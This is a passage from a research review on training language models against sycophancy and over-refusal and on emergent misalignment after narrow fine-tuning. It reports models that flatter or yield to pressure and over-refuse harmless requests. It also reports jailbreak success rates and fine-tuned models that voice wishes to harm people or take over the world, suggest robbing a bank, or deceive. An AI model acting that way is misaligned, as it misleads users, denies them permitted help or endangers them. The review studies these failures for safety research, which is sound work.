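| Llama-3.1 | AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3 | TruthfulQA | +12.6 | +12.6 | +17.5 | +6.9 |
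| Qwen3 | PopQA | +17.4 | +2.3 | +7.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3 | EX-FEVER | +4.5 | −6.3 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3 | AQuA | +9.9 | −1.7 | +7.2 | −2.6 |

When the user presented the note as an opinion, Llama-3.1's updating rate fell by almost as much on EX-FEVER (48.9 points) and by much more on AQuA (53.2 points). Accuracy before any feedback also changed, falling by 7.1 points on EX-FEVER and rising by 7.8 on PopQA. Because each rate depends on which questions the model first gets right, some of the change in the rates may come from a different set of questions.

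Adding the updating pairs undid all of the damage to updating on EX-FEVER and made the reduction in yielding only 6.5 points smaller. On AQuA, it turned a fall in yielding into a rise. Training on the updating pairs alone had equally unpredictable effects. Although the pairs contained no examples of bare pressure, they cut Llama-3.1's yielding by 26.4 points on PopQA and raised it by 20.7 points on TruthfulQA.

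Across all four models, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also worsened updating on at least one measure. Joint training produced mixed results in 7 of the 16. These counts include very small losses. Llama-3.1's 3-point drop on TruthfulQA, which has only 120 test questions, amounts to about two questions. The large losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA, which have 1,000 and 247 test questions, are better evidence that the problem is real.

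Training Qwen3 to hold firm made it yield more on all four datasets, the strangest result among the models. The sizes of the training sets may help explain it. Llama-3.1's baseline rates imply that it already resisted pressure on about 336 of the training questions, and it had exactly 336 anti-pressure pairs. The numbers for the other models match almost as closely. The pairs therefore seem to come from cases in which the model already behaved well, with the bad reply supplied for contrast. Qwen3 had the most such cases, 1,006, so it had the least to learn from its pairs.

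Ma and colleagues also ran SFT on the chosen replies alone, with the same examples and settings. Qwen3's yielding then fell slightly on three datasets and rose only on AQuA, so the rejected replies, or the way DPO uses them, probably caused much of the harm. Likelihood displacement could produce this effect, but the researchers didn't track the probabilities needed to confirm it.

### Why the two abilities are hard to separate

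To see whether yielding and updating use the same parts of the network, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributes when feedback shifts the model between the right and the wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, the 50 most influential neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating overlapped by 32 to 45, depending on the model. The two sets of 50 heads overlapped by 26 to 35. Two random sets of 50 neurons would almost never overlap. The researchers also copied the activations of the selected parts from a conversation with feedback into one without it. On PopQA, copying the top 5,000 reproduced 63–85% of the feedback's effect, so these parts influence the answer.

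The average changes in internal state also pointed in similar directions. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Some of this similarity may be an artefact, because the researchers computed both directions by comparing a conversation that has a second user message with one that has none. Both directions therefore include any effect of receiving a second message, whatever its content.

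The overlap helps explain where the training did harm for the two Llama models. Among the top 5,000 neurons, the overlap was 38–44% on TruthfulQA and PopQA, where anti-pressure training didn't reduce updating from the neutral note. It was 64–71% on EX-FEVER and AQuA, where updating fell by 18 to 54 points. Gemma doesn't fit the pattern, since its overlap was highest on AQuA, the only dataset where its updating from the neutral note improved.

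If the directions overlap, one remedy is to subtract from each the part that lies along the other, then steer the model with what remains. Steering adds a direction to the model's internal activations while it runs, without training. The researchers tried this on TruthfulQA in 36 settings and called a setting selective if yielding did not rise and both measures of updating improved. Removing the overlap increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10. With so few questions, one changed answer can determine whether a setting is selective, and Qwen3's only selective setting had just one more correct update on each measure. The largest gains came from steering Gemma's attention heads without removing the overlap, which cut yielding by 10.3 points and raised the two measures of updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points.

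### One behaviour or several

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result by comparing three other behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. They used simple sums and facts that the model could demonstrably get right, so missing knowledge couldn't explain its agreement with a false claim. For each behaviour they averaged the model's activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that didn't.

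In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering towards false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 points on average across layers, and changed the more affected of the other two behaviours by only 1.0. The behaviours separated less cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering that changed praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9.

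This result may be compatible with the overlap between yielding and updating, because the experiments compare different things. Yielding and updating both replace an earlier answer after a new message, so they probably share some mechanisms. In the experiments of Vennemeyer and colleagues, the model agrees with a claim it has learned is true or one it has learned is false, and the distance between the two directions may partly reflect how the model encodes that difference. A developer could therefore find it easy to suppress agreement with claims the model has learned are false, yet still struggle to make it resist pressure without ignoring evidence. Neither steering experiment shows that training would separate behaviors the way steering does, because training can change many parts of the network at once.

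According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what the user has produced, and a model can give it without changing its position on anything. A test that counts abandoned answers would miss this praise. Two models with the same overall sycophancy score can also fail for different reasons, according to *Gotta Catch them all*, so they may need different targeted fixes.

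### Training on one cue and testing on others

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of transfer. In consistency training, the model first answers a plain question. Researchers then add a cue that should make no difference, such as "I think the answer is B", and fine-tune the model to give its original answer. The method needs no answer key, but it also trains the model to keep its original answer when that answer is wrong.

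Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on prompts whose only cue was a suggested answer, chosen at random so that some suggestions were correct. They tested it on new tasks with that cue and eight others that were not used in training. They also trained a control model on its own answers to plain questions. For most cues, they measured how much more often a model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, they measured how often the model changed its answer.

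| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Example with a wrong label in the prompt | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Faulty argument in the prompt | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training on suggested answers carried over well to "Are you sure?", although that question names no alternative answer. It helped little against faulty arguments, perhaps because the model has to find the flaw in an argument rather than ignore it. It did not reduce the effect of option order, where there is no extra text to ignore.

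Varying the wording made a large difference. Training on 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, as well as a negated version, reduced the average effect of the untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% for a single version and 12% for the control. This is close to a fair test of breadth because the fault and the method stayed the same, although it varies only the wording.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared consistency training with DPO on five Google models. For DPO, they used the model's reply to the plain question as the chosen response and its reply to the question with a cue as the rejected one. They also tried a variant that trains the model's internal activations, rather than its output, to match those for the plain question. The share of questions on which Gemma 3 4B avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from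 62.1% to 74.0% with output training, 73.3% with activation training and 66.1% with DPO. DPO did best on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, raising the share from 48.9% to 72.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started at 86.0%, DPO lowered the share to 73.0%, while output training raised it to 89.2%.

As with Qwen3, DPO harmed the model that was least sycophantic to begin with. A model that already ignores most suggestions will usually answer well with or without the cue. Unless someone filters out pairs in which both answers are good, DPO then makes good answers less likely. This explanation is a guess, but it suggests checking that the rejected responses are actually sycophantic.

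The source of the responses mattered even more for side effects. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Output training on Gemini's own answers lowered accuracy only to 89.1%. The same method, applied to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. However, on one test, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers had included no data to prevent over-refusal, and expect that adding some would help.

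Output and activation training also had different effects inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, output training made the answers to the two versions of a question more alike but moved the activations for those versions further apart. The cue therefore still affected the model internally, even though the answers had improved.

Both studies tested sycophancy using only wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether the trained models would still accept a correct one. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that such models might learn to ignore too much, and that the method can make both good and bad behaviour consistent. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a result by Africa and Mani that the method can worsen misalignment already present in a model.

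### Advice without an answer key

Many requests for advice have no correct answer to judge a reply against. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a model endorses what the user has done or plans to do. For general questions, the target is the rate among human advisers, who endorse the user in about half of the answers that take a clear stance. The target is zero when the user states an intent to cause harm.

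PlurPO starts from a prompt that describes a conflict. The model lists people besides the user whom the situation affects and writes ten varied replies. A frozen copy of the model then judges whether each reply's stance is acceptable from the viewpoint of the user and of each affected person. A reply judged acceptable from every viewpoint becomes the chosen response, and one judged unacceptable from any viewpoint becomes the rejected response. The prompts are narrow but the criterion is fairly general, and the procedure needs no human labels.

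PlurPO reduced Qwen3-8B's endorsement rate from 82.6% to 48.9% on general questions and from 52.3% to 2.8% on statements of harmful intent. The rate counts only replies that take an explicit stance, and on general questions the share of such replies rose from 11.5% before training to 28.2% after it. Per thousand replies to these questions, endorsements rose from about 95 to 138, but the endorsement rate fell because criticisms rose from about 20 to 144. On statements of harmful intent, endorsements fell from about 82 to 24 per thousand replies.

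A DPO baseline in the same study shows that a falling loss doesn't guarantee less sycophancy. For each general question, the researchers preferred replies that took the same stance as one human adviser's answer over replies that didn't. By the third pass through the data, the model ranked every training pair correctly and the loss was almost zero. Yet on new questions it endorsed the user 89.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% before training. The confidence intervals overlap, so endorsement may not have increased, but it didn't approach the human rate. The same method worked much better on harmful intent, where it cut endorsement from 52.3% to 8.4%. The right stance there was always criticism, whereas on general questions it varied from case to case and the training signal for each came from one non-expert.

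PlurPO's success also depended on its loss, which adds a term to DPO that directly rewards giving the chosen reply a high probability. Endorsement on a separate set of general questions was 57.3% with that term and 80.2% without it. Adding the term to the baseline didn't help, so the judgements of the affected people seem to matter too. But nothing in the objective makes training stop at the human rate. Endorsement fell from 83% after one round to 70% and then 45%, and the researchers had tuned their settings on other data to finish near the target.

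The training had odd side effects. After the main stage, the model answered as someone in the user's story in 26.7% of its replies to statements of harmful intent, for example by describing that person's hurt feelings. An extra round of preference training reduced this to 4.9%. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, PlurPO made the model less likely to clear posters whom readers had blamed, but more likely to blame posters whom readers had cleared. A test found no significant decline in instruction following.

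Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to stay neutral. It almost never explicitly endorsed harmful plans, but it often accepted the user's framing and offered reassurance. When someone admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that the user's feelings were valid and did not address the cheating. Any narrow fix carries this risk, since a model can stop the behavior the test measures and still flatter in another way. How well PlurPO transfers remains uncertain because the researchers trained a separate model for each of their four datasets. They showed, however, that preference pairs made with Qwen3-8B also worked for the larger Qwen3-32B.

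### Changing only a few words

When a child in autism therapy gives a wrong answer or changes the subject, the therapist should calmly repeat or simplify the instruction without praising the mistake. Language models often go along with the child instead. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) built 912 preference pairs from such dialogues in Chinese, making small edits to distinguish the good reply from the bad one. Their version of DPO gives more weight to the words in the rejected reply that differ from the chosen one, and less to the words they share.

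In a version of Qwen2.5-7B already fine-tuned on therapy dialogues, plain DPO raised the share of replies that a human expert judged non-sycophantic from 57.1% to 87.9%, and the weighted version raised it to 92.9%. The two methods differed more in their side effects. Plain DPO nearly doubled the average reply length and raised the share of repeated four-word sequences from 1.0% to 4.1%, while the weighted version lowered that share to 0.3%. Plain DPO had changed the probabilities of words shared by the preferred and rejected replies more than necessary, and it had made the model less likely to stop at the end of a complete reply. On ordinary therapy dialogues, repetition rose from 0.6% to 4.3% with plain DPO and to 0.9% with the weighted version.

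When Lai and colleagues dropped the requirement for small edits, plain DPO did slightly worse, with 84.1% non-sycophantic replies instead of 86.8% as judged by GPT-4.1, although the displacement theory predicts trouble from pairs that differ so little. The gap was five dialogues out of 182, and the edited replies were short enough that changing a few words altered much of the text. The researchers also present results on a second sycophancy dataset as evidence of transfer, with 73.5% accuracy for the weighted loss and 70.8% for plain DPO. But they trained on nine tenths of that dataset and tested on the rest, so the result shows that the method can be reused on another problem, not that a model trained on therapy dialogues becomes less sycophantic elsewhere.

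## Experiments that train refusal, or train against too much of it

Refusal is a harder target than sycophancy because a harmful request and a harmless one can share almost all their words. For example, a burglar and a locksmith's apprentice might ask the same question about a lock. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 twice for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. The model answered in full when the request was dry and technical, but refused when it was blunter. It is hard to defend both responses, since both requests sought the same information.

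Training that changes how a model responds to harmful requests also tends to change how it responds to harmless ones, and vice versa. For example, consistency training against jailbreaks made Gemini refuse more harmless requests.

### Two error rates

A test of refusal needs both harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model helps with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses:

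$$R_{\mathrm{harm}}=\frac{\#\{\text{harmful prompts answered}\}}{\#\{\text{harmful prompts}\}},\qquad R_{\mathrm{over}}=\frac{\#\{\text{harmless prompts refused}\}}{\#\{\text{harmless prompts}\}}$$

The harmless prompts are usually borderline ones that look harmful, because few models refuse to give a pancake recipe.

Suppose a model is given 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. It complies with 30 of the harmful prompts and refuses 10 of the harmless ones. Its developer then trains it on refusals until it refuses everything. Harmful compliance falls from 30% to 0%, but over-refusal rises from 10% to 100%. A developer who tested only on harmful prompts would conclude that the training had worked.

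In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several defences against attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One cut the attacks' success rate to 5.46%, but the model then refused 75.96% of harmless prompts.

A simple model of refusal produces almost the same numbers. Suppose a language model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for borderline harmless requests and on 1 for harmful ones. With the threshold at 0.5, the model refuses 31% of the harmless requests and complies with 31% of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to −0.645 cuts harmful compliance to 5% but raises over-refusal to 74%. To get both rates down to 5%, the two centres would have to be 3.3 apart instead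 of 1. Training can raise the scores of all requests, which trades one error for the other, or move the two groups' scores further apart, which can reduce both errors. Only a study that reports both error rates can show which of these happened.

### Refusal training on some groups, tested on another

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, wrote 43,961 prompts designed to make a model produce hate speech about one of 16 groups, in English or Portuguese. They tested 14 models that had already been through their developers' general training, and found that this training had not made the models refuse equally across groups. Within one model, the defence rate (the share of prompts handled safely) differed by as much as 42 percentage points depending on the group. In English, it was on average about 12 points above the mean for prompts about Black people and 8 points below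 it for prompts about people with disabilities.

The researchers then tried a targeted fix on a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. They built preference pairs in which the rejected response was the model's own harmful output and the chosen one was a refusal written by Google's Gemini. In one DPO run they left out every prompt about Native Americans, yet the defence rate on about 2,000 such prompts rose from 0.32 to 0.73. In a second run they left out the type of harmful prompt the model had handled worst, and the defence rate on that type rose from 0.06 to 0.39.

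So refusal training can transfer to cases that are missing from the data. But in the first run, those cases were fairly similar to the training cases. The same generator had written all the prompts, using the same kinds of scenario and types of attack, so the main difference was the group. On an unfamiliar type of prompt, which is a harder test, the trained model still complied 61% of the time.

Brito and colleagues take the result as evidence that even a small model can learn a general concept of harm. But, as they acknowledge, they included no harmless prompts. A model that had learned to refuse anything mentioning a minority group, or anything written in this elaborate style, would have scored just as well. A few hundred ordinary questions about the same groups would help distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear from the study how the training affected the model's other abilities.

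Results from a 1B model also don't establish what would happen in a larger one. In the Qwen family, the average defence rate rose from 2% to 16% between the 1.7B and 32B models, but the standard deviation across groups grew from 0.004 to 0.062. Larger models may have more room to learn separate rules for separate groups, in which case training on 15 groups would do less to make them defend a sixteenth. But they may also be better at recognising what the groups have in common. This Llama model was also unusual because it defended against 36% of the English prompts before the extra training, more than some models 30 times its size.

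### Why correct examples can still produce over-refusal

The obvious remedy for over-refusal is to include borderline harmless prompts in the training data, with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why models trained this way still refuse some of them. Their explanation concerns gradients. A training example's gradient shows how its loss would change with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. The explanation has four steps:

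1. Refusals resemble one another, so the harmful examples push the weights in similar directions. Just ten directions contained 82–89% of the average harmful gradient's energy (its squared length).
2. These pushes also make a refusal more probable on a borderline harmless prompt.
3. They may make a helpful answer to that prompt more probable too, but usually by less.
4. The balance on that prompt therefore tips towards refusal, although no training example calls for refusing it.

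Write $m=\log p(\text{refusal})-\log p(\text{helpful answer})$ for the model's leaning towards refusal on a borderline prompt. Let $\mathbf{g}_r$ and $\mathbf{g}_h$ be the gradients for training it to refuse that prompt and to help with it, and let $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ be the average gradient of the harmful examples. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples then changes the leaning by

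$$\Delta m\approx\eta\,\langle\mathbf{g}_r-\mathbf{g}_h,\ \bar{\mathbf{g}}\rangle.$$

The leaning rises whenever the harmful examples have more in common with refusing the borderline prompt than with helping.

For borderline prompts, the proposed remedy removes the part of the helpful updates that lies along the ten refusal directions. It leaves the harmful updates unchanged, because weakening them might make the model less safe. A made-up network with two weights shows why it can work to remove part of the update that teaches the model to help. Let $\bar{\mathbf{g}}=(1,0)$, so that the first weight is the refusal direction, and let $\mathbf{g}_r=(0.8,\,0.3)$ and $\mathbf{g}_h=(0.2,\,0.6)$.

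The harmful step raises $m$ by $0.6\eta$. An ordinary helpful step makes the helpful answer more probable, but it makes the refusal more probable almost as fast, so $m$ falls by only $0.06\eta$. Projection replaces $\mathbf{g}_h$ with $(0,\,0.6)$. The helpful answer now gains slightly less than before, but the refusal gains much less, so $m$ falls by $0.18\eta$. This correction is three times as strong, but in this example it is still smaller than the increase from the harmful step, so projection can weaken the interference without cancelling it.

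The interference isn't universal. In the three models tested, the condition that guarantees a pull towards refusal held for 70–84% of borderline prompts, and the condition under which projection helps held for 70–76%. The correlation between predicted and measured pulls was only 0.24 to 0.37. Chen, Hao and colleagues therefore present the interference as one cause of over-refusal among others.

Their full method, GOAL, adds a second loss that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts. They fine-tuned each model on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 everyday prompts with answers, and 100 borderline prompts with helpful answers. The ordinary SFT runs used the same data and settings. The table gives percentages. OR-Bench-Hard and OKTest contain borderline but harmless prompts. The training data included other prompts from OR-Bench-Hard but none from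 OKTest. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Training | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, OKTest | Harmful compliance | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | None added | 37.8 | 36.0 | 2.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Ordinary SFT | 41.9 | 25.3 | 2.3 | 50.2 |
| Gemma-7B | GOAL | 29.9 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | None added | 73.5 | 24.0 | 0.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary SFT | 34.0 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 47.0 |
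| Llama-2-7B | GOAL | 23.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | None added | 80.0 | 28.0 | 0.2 | 53.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | Ordinary SFT | 41.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | GOAL | 27.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 53.6 |

For the Llama models, ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correctly labelled examples produced most of the reduction in over-refusal. Training on a hundred borderline prompts, mixed with harmful and everyday ones, cut over-refusal by more than two thirds on a benchmark that none of those prompts came from. Gemma illustrates the theory better, because ordinary SFT slightly raised its over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard even though every label was correct. Projection alone reduced over-refusal on that benchmark by a further 6 to 11 points in all three models, but its effect on OKTest ranged from zero to 11 points.

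Safety and general ability hardly changed. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by at most 0.7 points. Llama-2-7B became slightly less safe, with its unsafe responses rising from one to seven out of 516 with GOAL, and to eleven with ordinary SFT. These are old models, and the two Llamas were very cautious to begin with, so there was a lot of over-refusal to remove. A newer model that over-refuses less might gain less.

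### Choosing or rebuilding the pairs

Other researchers change the training data rather than the algorithm. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) select 30,000 of the 259,000 preference pairs in five safety datasets. For each pair, they subtract the model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then choose a set of pairs whose differences are large and point in many directions, so that the model learns something different from each pair.

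On Llama-3.2-3B, attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time before training. This fell to 18.9% after training on 30,000 random pairs, 3.4% after training on the selected pairs and 2.3% after training on all the pairs. The study's utility score rose from 0.525 before training to 0.541, 0.576 and 0.603 respectively. That score averages one test of truthfulness and one on toxic language, so it does not measure abilities such as mathematics or coding.

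Part of the benefit may come from choosing pairs whose responses differ greatly inside the model. When researchers trained a model to refuse more, pairs with very similar responses made it refuse less. But when Zhang, Nian and colleagues ignored variety and picked the pairs with the largest differences, the success rate on one set of attacks rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. A more varied set therefore worked better, at least for resisting attacks. This is close to a fair test of breadth, because the pool, the number of pairs and the loss stayed the same.

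Over-refusal is harder to judge from this study. A rival selection method, which needs a preliminary training run to filter out unstable pairs, reduced the success rate of three kinds of attack on an 8B Llama model to zero, but the resulting model also refused 39% of harmless prompts. The researchers report no such failure for their own method, but their main scores, like those of Brito and colleagues, wouldn't get worse if the model became more cautious overall.

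Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, rebuild the preference pairs to account for both safety and helpfulness. Their method, NEST, has the model write 50 replies to each prompt. One scoring model rates each reply's helpfulness, $r$, and another rates its harmfulness, $c$, which is negative if the reply is harmless. NEST chooses the sufficiently safe reply with the lowest product $r\times c$. A curt refusal with $r=0.2$ and $c=-2$ gets −0.4, while a reply that explains the danger and suggests an alternative, with $r=1.5$ and $c=-1.5$, gets −2.25 and is preferred. The rejected reply is normally the most harmful of the 50.

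The researchers compared NEST with DPO on the original pairs from a public safety dataset. Harmful compliance was lower with NEST for the Alpaca model (58.1% versus 66.3%) and Vicuna (3.5% versus 7.6%), and close to zero with both methods for Mistral. Overlap with reference answers to ordinary prompts, a crude measure of general ability, was one to two points lower with NEST on all three models.

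The safety gains may have come simply from using replies the model wrote itself, rather than from the helpfulness score. In a separate test on Alpaca, choosing a safe reply at random gave a harmful compliance rate of 11.9%, against 13.3% for the product rule. After further training on ordinary instructions, both rates rose to about 61%.

NEST also has an SFT version, which replaces stock refusals with explanations of why a particular request is harmful. According to the gradient account, over-refusal is partly caused by the sameness of refusals, and half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began with the same few words. But training on varied explanations did not reduce over-refusal in a test on Llama-3-8B, as it should have if sameness were the main cause. The model refused 9.6% of 250 harmless prompts after training on varied explanations and 9.2% after training on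 stock refusals, a difference of one prompt. It refused 75.5% and 76.0% of harmful prompts respectively.

The varied explanations did last better. When the researchers then trained both models on school mathematics problems, the refusal rate on another set of harmful prompts fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the model trained on varied explanations. Harmless, ordinary training thus undid much of the safety training in both models. A developer who continues training a model after adding a refusal fix should therefore test the fix again at the end.

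### From refusing to answering safely

All these methods have the model decide whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI's earlier safety training did the same, teaching models to answer fully if a request seemed innocent and refuse if it was harmful. For GPT-5, OpenAI used safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe and which is based on the safety of the model's answer instead of the request.

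The training begins with SFT on three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores each answer for helpfulness, $h$, and another for safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

The same question could come from a student or a criminal. A complete set of instructions might score $h=1$ and $s=0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the general principle, with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, earns 0.6. If adding some risky detail raised $h$ to 0.9 but lowered $s$ to 0.5, the reward would drop to 0.45. The model no longer has to guess who is asking to do reasonably well. A refusal with a useful explanation also earns more than a bare apology, because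 the explanation raises $h$.

To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data, and differed only in their approach to safety. This makes the experiment one of the cleaner comparisons of a narrow criterion with a more general one. The researchers tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

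The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers than the refusal-trained version to ambiguous requests, and about as many to clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although its unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

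The study measures over-refusal only indirectly, through helpfulness. Among safe answers to harmless requests, helpfulness improved slightly. For malicious requests, it rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal automatically gets the lowest score on that scale, so any refusal with useful advice would count as an improvement. Because all the test prompts were safety-related, the results don't show whether the new training affected general ability.

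Human reviewers also rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so this adds little to the controlled comparison, but it does show that OpenAI could use the approach in a product without an obvious loss of safety.

Unlike a refusal, which reveals nothing, a partial answer is safe only if the reward model correctly judges which details are dangerous. The product formula makes this risk of safe completion easy to overlook. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It steers internal activations so that the model still refuses harmful requests but explains why and suggests something constructive.

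## Narrow fine-tuning that spreads, and ways to contain it

Targeted training relies on a narrow dataset producing a narrow change. Some of the best evidence against this comes from researchers who deliberately trained models on bad examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. On questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misconduct that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow area.

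How often misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect is real, though. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with larger tests, misalignment rose by 13 percentage points on their general test of conduct and 23 points on a test of deception.

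OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) extended the result to other subjects and looked for its cause. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activations into separate features. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers, almost completely for the model trained on insecure code but only partly for one trained on bad legal information.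 On this account, the bad examples strengthen a character the model had already learned in pretraining, and the model then answers every question as that character.

Emergent misalignment can also follow from training that resembles an ordinary fix. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues triggered it by removing a model's refusals in a single domain, such as cybersecurity. Training against over-refusal also removes refusals, although only for harmless requests if the data is good.

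### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Training a model only on bad medical advice can make it misbehave on other subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this. An earlier post on the same work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes the main experiment. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. The researchers then added a KL penalty, which penalised changes in the model's behaviour on parallel questions from other subjects. The new model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

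So the model can learn the narrow behaviour, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. The general solution fitted the medical data better, needed a smaller change to the weights and lost less performance when the researchers added noise to them. When they removed the penalty from a narrowly trained model and continued training, it drifted back to general misalignment.

It seems odd that a model which misbehaves everywhere should do better on a purely medical dataset. In the discussion below the post, one suggestion is that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions before it misbehaves, and the training loss punishes rare failures of recognition severely. Suppose the general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8 on every medical question, for an average loss of $-\log 0.8=0.22$. The narrow model gives it 0.9 on 95% of the questions but mistakes the other 5% for something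 else and gives it 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at 0.86, but so is its loss:

$$-0.95\log 0.9-0.05\log 0.01=0.10+0.23=0.33$$

A commenter objected that models are very good at telling when a question is medical, so this filter should rarely fail. Another commenter found the result less surprising because GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. Learning a personality may be easier than learning a conditional rule. Both explanations would apply to good traits too, but the experiment tested only a bad one.

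### Ten datasets and sixteen faults

Insecure code and dangerous medical advice are extreme training data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether more ordinary faults also spread. They built ten datasets, each with 1,000 examples of one fault in one subject, such as sycophancy in business advice, needless refusal in history, invented facts in medicine or deliberately shallow work in coding. They kept only examples in which one AI model identified the fault and another, acting as a safety reviewer, did not flag the response as unsafe.

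Each fine-tuned model answered 200 multiple-choice questions on each of sixteen faults. A fault counted as emergent if the model chose the bad option significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase was larger than the usual drift after training on harmless facts. In GPT-4.1, each of the ten datasets increased the fault it targeted the most but also increased others.

A fault emerged in 95 of the 426 held-out combinations of model, dataset and fault in a wider collection, which also included harmless datasets and ordinary training data mixed with bad examples. In 81 of those 95 cases, the rate at which the model chose the bad option rose by more than two percentage points. Models chose the bad option about 3% of the time before fine-tuning, so a two-point rise is large in relative terms, but it is far smaller than the 40% rate of misaligned answers that followed bad medical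 training.

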